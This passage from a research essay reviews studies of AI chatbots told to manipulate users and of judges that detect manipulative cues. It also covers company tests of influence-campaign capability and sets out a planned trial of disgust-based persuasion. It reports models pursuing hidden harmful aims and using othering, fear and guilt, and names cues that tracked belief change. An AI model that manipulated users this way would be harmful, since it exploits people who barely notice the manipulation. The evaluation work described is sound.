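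These exceptions don't show that manipulative cues worked. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judge only on that subject. The explicit prompt also changed more than the number of cues. In the health conversations, participants rated the model's knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 with the explicit prompt and 2.8 with the non-explicit one, so the model may have just been a better conversation partner.

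The study also measured actions, which most trials of persuasive chatbots do not. After the policy conversations, 40% of the explicit group and 39% of the non-explicit group agreed to sign a petition for the model's side, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. Talking to the model did not reliably increase how much of their bonus participants gave to a campaign group. In finance, about 61% of those who talked to the model staked a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of the card group. In health, neither prompt affected what people did. The explicit and non-explicit prompts did not differ reliably in their effect on actions in any domain.

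Participants barely noticed whether the model had been told to manipulate them. On policy topics, they rated its balance 3.5 out of 5 with those instructions and 3.7 without them, and found it equally helpful. Asking users whether a chatbot manipulated them would therefore be a poor test. Where users live also matters, because results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

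### Fear, guilt and othering

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues appeared in the policy conversations that changed people's beliefs. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to when the model cast doubt on sources such as the news media, or used "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad characteristics to an out-group or blaming it unfairly. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did.

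Guilt appeals were associated with fewer donations in Petrova and colleagues' dialogues, but this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the individual cues, so the model may have used fear or guilt in response to users who were already resisting.

The topic discussed could explain the positive associations. Some Americans discussed whether to end federal funding for public broadcasters, a topic on which casting doubt on the media is an obvious argument for a model to make. If people's views on broadcasting are also easier to change than their views on Medicaid, doubt about the media will correlate with belief change even if it persuades nobody.

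Besides the four cues above, the judge looked for false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity, and attempts to make users doubt their own perception. Disgust is not among these eight cues. Experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped choose the cues.

Othering and maligning comes closest to covering disgust, because propagandists often make a group seem disgusting in order to turn people against it. A reply that called migrants filthy would count, but a revolting description of spoiled beef would not unless it also blamed somebody unfairly. The beef description might count as an appeal to fear if it exaggerated the danger, since the researchers define that category as stimulating "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. A model could malign a group as lazy or dishonest without disgusting anyone, so the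 association between othering and belief change is not evidence about disgust.

### How well a judge recognizes cues

The judge performed much worse on difficult examples than on easy ones. It answered correctly on 94.8% of a set of clear cases that outside experts had labelled. Akbulut and colleagues then assembled a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people without specialist training label each one. The judge agreed with these labellers only 57.3% of the time, and they found no cue in about 30% of the replies it flagged.

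The human labels may also have been wrong. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder cases agreed more with the judge (0.15) than with the human labels (−0.05), but even 0.15 is only slightly above the chance level of 0. The categories also seem hard to apply. For example, "Without this technology, dangerous men will walk free" could be an exaggeration or a fair warning, and telling which requires knowing the facts.

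However, false alarms probably do not explain most of the cues. In simulated conversations where the model was told to help someone decide rather than persuade them, the judge found cues in only 1.9% of replies.

A cue for disgust would be even harder to define. If the judge flagged every revolting detail, it would penalize an honest answer about what happens in a slaughterhouse. A definition based on Noggle's idea of a fitting emotion might cover revolting details that are exaggerated, unrepresentative or irrelevant to the user's question. To validate it, researchers would need examples of each kind, along with accurate and relevant descriptions that are just as unpleasant. Otherwise the judge could score well by spotting words like "pus".

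Testers should measure how often a model uses disgust under several different prompts. If it writes revolting things only when told to use disgust, someone could misuse it, but it has a worse propensity if it also does so when told only to persuade, or without any instruction.

### Predicting belief change instead of counting cues

A detector would be more useful if the conversations it flagged were also the ones that changed people's beliefs. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some groups, the model had a list of manipulative tactics and a hidden aim that was either benign or harmful, such as encouraging risky investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

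The researchers then had GPT-4o score each conversation using prompts from four existing systems for assessing manipulation or persuasion. Eight of the nine scores were practically unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. These comparisons put the systems at a slight disadvantage because the researchers measured the size of the change in either direction, so a conversation that moved someone away from the model's position counted as much as one that moved them towards it.

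Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the detectors' results. But the predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change for every participant would have been almost as accurate.

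The models' access to the participants' replies also made the test easier. A user who writes "that's a good point, I hadn't thought of that" partly reveals whether they were persuaded. The initial rating helps too, since someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up. Information about each person's background and personality made little consistent difference.

These errors did not cancel out over thousands of conversations. With only the transcript and initial rating, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, and those of Llama 3.1 70B were 2.8 points too high. A constant error would not matter when comparing two versions of a message, because it would affect both equally. However, Llama's predictions were less accurate when the chatbot had a harmful aim than when it had a benign one, because it overestimated the change. If it similarly overestimated how persuasive revolting text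 is, its predictions could show an effect of 2 or 3 points where none existed.

For now, such predictions could help researchers choose which conversations to examine, but they cannot replace human participants. Nobody knows whether the predictions hold for lasting changes in belief, because the study measured beliefs only right after the conversation.

### What AI companies report

Recent reports from AI companies rarely include tests on people, and their results provide little evidence about emotion. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the only test of manipulation is a word game called MakeMeSay. The model has 15 turns to trick another model into saying a secret word, without using the word or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concludes that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. But a model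 could do badly at this game and still be able to make a lonely person feel guilty for logging off.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a more realistic simulation, in which the model runs a fake social media campaign for several weeks. It has to create accounts, post messages and recover when the platform bans it. In one scenario, the aim is to discourage people from voting for a candidate. In the other, the model has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotionally charged messages, which is the closest any of these tests comes to emotional manipulation.

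A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 on the first scenario and 28.5 on the second, while the ordinary version refused both tasks. The scores are in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier, for models that can run such campaigns almost unaided and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. In July, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 5 as "well below" the capability needed to run an operation autonomously.

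Anthropic nonetheless calls the result inconclusive, for two reasons. Mythos 5.1 scored so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate models near the threshold, and Claude simulated the targets. That caution seems right, because the simulation can show that a model will write inflammatory posts and keep a campaign going, but it can't show that the posts would make real people angry.

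Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies that reports tests on people. It first published some of the results in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers harmful manipulation among other risks. The later paper by Akbulut and colleagues added data on how often the model used manipulative cues.

### A trial for disgust

To test for disgust, researchers could randomly assign participants to one of four groups and have them read a message against a plan to halve meat inspections. The first three messages give the same facts in different words.

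| Group | Example from the message |
|---|---|
| Dry | "Inspectors found advanced bacterial spoilage on a side of beef that the plant had approved the day before." |
| Disgusting | "Inspectors found a side of beef slimy with bacterial rot that the plant had approved the day before." |
| Angering | "The plant had approved this side of beef just the day before. It took inspectors to catch the advanced bacterial spoilage." |
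| No argument | A message about something unrelated |

The main test compares the disgusting version with the dry one. The angering version shows whether another negative emotion would work as well as disgust, and comparing the dry version with no argument shows how persuasive the facts are alone.

Even the word "slimy" might suggest more dangerous bacteria than "advanced spoilage" does, so before the trial, other readers should list the facts they learned from each version, and the researchers should rewrite any pair that produces different lists. The model under test should write the messages, since the trial is meant to measure what it can do. It should write several messages on each of several subjects, such as sewage and hospital hygiene, so that the result does not depend on one memorable sentence about beef.

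The first trial should use fixed messages, because the facts are hard to control in conversation. A disgusted user might ask about food poisoning while a calm one asks about the budget, and the model would tell them different things. If the fixed messages work, a second trial could use live conversations in which the model draws on the same list of facts in every group. The researchers would still have to count the claims in each conversation, since a difference in how much information each group received could explain the result.

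#### What to measure

A pilot should first confirm that the disgusting version disgusts people. If it raises disgust as much as Clifford and Jerit's news story did (0.28 standard deviations), about 200 readers per version would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers should not run the expensive trial until the model passes this check, or they could get another null result that doesn't show whether disgust persuades.

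In the main trial, participants should rate their support for the plan from 0 to 100. They should also report how nauseated, disgusted and angry they feel, how common they think contamination is, and how many people they expect the plan to make ill. A random half of each group should answer these additional questions before rating their support, and the other half afterwards.

Participants should also judge something unrelated, such as whether a man who dodged a train fare deserves a fine. The pattern of answers would help to separate the explanations:

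- If only the disgusting version beats the dry one, and people's beliefs about harm do not differ, disgust itself is the likeliest cause.
- If the angering version does just as well, the cause is more likely to be emotion in general, or livelier writing.
- If readers of the disgusting version also expect more illness, the wording may have persuaded them by changing what they believe about the danger.
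- If they are harsher on the fare dodger too, the message probably put them in a more negative mood.

Because a judgment can also shape people's beliefs about harm, the researchers could run another experiment and tell every participant the true rate of contamination. If the disgusting version still had the same advantage, a mistaken belief about the rate could not explain it.

#### How many people

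A useful benchmark is 2.3 percentage points, the advantage of telling chatbots to give facts over the basic prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points, this is a d of about 0.077. By the power formula given earlier, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 15.7 / (2.3 / 30)² ≈ 2,700

Four groups would need about 10,800 people, slightly more than Akbulut and colleagues recruited.

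The effect could easily be smaller than that. Researchers can detect smaller effects with the same number of people if they ask for everyone's opinion beforehand, because they can then adjust for differences in people's starting views. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the number of people needed falls by 64% (the square of 0.8).

| Effect | Size in points | People per group | With an earlier rating |
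|---|---|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin's estimate for unrelated disgust | 3.3 | 1,300 | 470 |
| Advantage of asking for facts | 2.3 | 2,700 | 960 |
| Rough estimate for a mildly disgusting text (d = 0.056) | 1.7 | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| 40% of a 2.3-point effect, after a month | 0.9 | 17,000 | 6,000 |

If participants also rated their opinion beforehand, 2,700 people per group would be enough for every row except the last. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it, so it would be better to ask a week or two in advance, among questions on other subjects.

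The last row assumes that disgust fades at about the same rate as the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots, which nobody has tested. A follow-up after a month would still be worthwhile, because it could show that disgust lasts unusually well or that readers of the disgusting version have forgotten more of the facts. But finding no reliable difference at that point wouldn't rule out a small lasting effect. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, the researchers should recruit about 3,400 per group. They should also check whether more people drop out of the group that reads the disgusting version than out of the others.

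The trial would be least conclusive about whether disgust works better than anger. If wording that evokes disgust added 2.3 points and wording that evokes anger added 1, detecting the 1.3-point difference would take about 8,400 people per group, or 3,000 if participants also gave a rating beforehand.

#### Participants who guess the purpose

Someone who reads about slimy beef and then rates their disgust may guess what the researchers expect. They might give that answer to be helpful, or resist it, as some participants in the large bitter-drink replication may have done.

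Showing each person only one version helps. The dry, disgusting and angering messages all argue for the same side, so the pressure to agree should be much the same in all three. The group that saw no argument would not feel the same pressure, so comparisons with that group are less reliable.

Researchers could also measure how much participants' wish to please them affects the ratings. They could tell a random subset of participants which way they expect opinions to move, then compare that group's ratings with everyone else's. If an open hint shifts the ratings by only half a point, unspoken expectations are unlikely to explain a gap of 2 points. Another check is to see whether participants will give up money, as Akbulut and colleagues did by letting people give part of their bonus to a cause. Someone who only wants to please the researchers has less reason to do that than to move a slider.

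#### Simulated users

Researchers could run the whole trial on simulated users in an afternoon, but a language model playing a reader has no body and can't have a visceral reaction. Its answers would show how models predict people will react to disgusting text. If it has learned from its training data that disgust makes people harsher, it may reproduce the large effects in the early experiments rather than the small ones in the replications.

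Simulated users can also distort measures of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues had a model play the participant in policy conversations, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies with the explicit prompt and 22.3% with the non-explicit one, more than twice the rates with real people. They attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They could also use more adversarial prompts in the simulated conversations than would have been acceptable with people.

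Even so, simulations are an inexpensive way to find out when a model starts to use revolting language. For example, researchers could vary how stubborn the simulated user is and see whether the model becomes more graphic when the user resists. They could then test the most worrying cases with people.

#### The ethics of disgusting people

A short passage about rotten meat is unlikely to do most readers lasting harm, but it could be worse for someone with an eating disorder, a phobia of vomiting or an obsessive fear of contamination. The researchers should warn all participants, whichever version they will receive, that they may read unpleasant descriptions, and let them leave without losing their payment. Some of the most easily disgusted people would probably decline, so the trial might underestimate the effect on the general public.

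Trying to persuade people without their knowledge is a more serious problem. Shen and colleagues got an ethics board's approval for their deception, avoided high-stakes subjects, and told every participant about the model's hidden aim at the end. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had been done to them.

A follow-up after a month makes it harder to debrief participants. If the researchers explain everything on the first day, they may undo the effect they want to measure. If they wait, people may spend a month with a political opinion that an experiment gave them. A reasonable compromise is to use only true claims and avoid subjects on which participants will soon vote. The researchers would immediately tell everyone that the message was one-sided and written by an AI, and show them the best arguments for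 the other side. They would explain the purpose of the different wordings only after the follow-up. The early disclosure and opposing arguments would probably weaken any lasting effect, which is another reason not to read too much into a null result after a month.

Using an invented policy would avoid changing anyone's real political views. But people might be unusually easy to persuade about it, as they were about the fictional drug in the fear experiment.

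The trial should also not try to make participants disgusted by a group of people. The harm could continue after researchers explain the study to participants, and it would fall on people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can try to evoke disgust at a dirty factory but not at immigrants, so even a successful trial would leave the most dangerous use of disgust untested.
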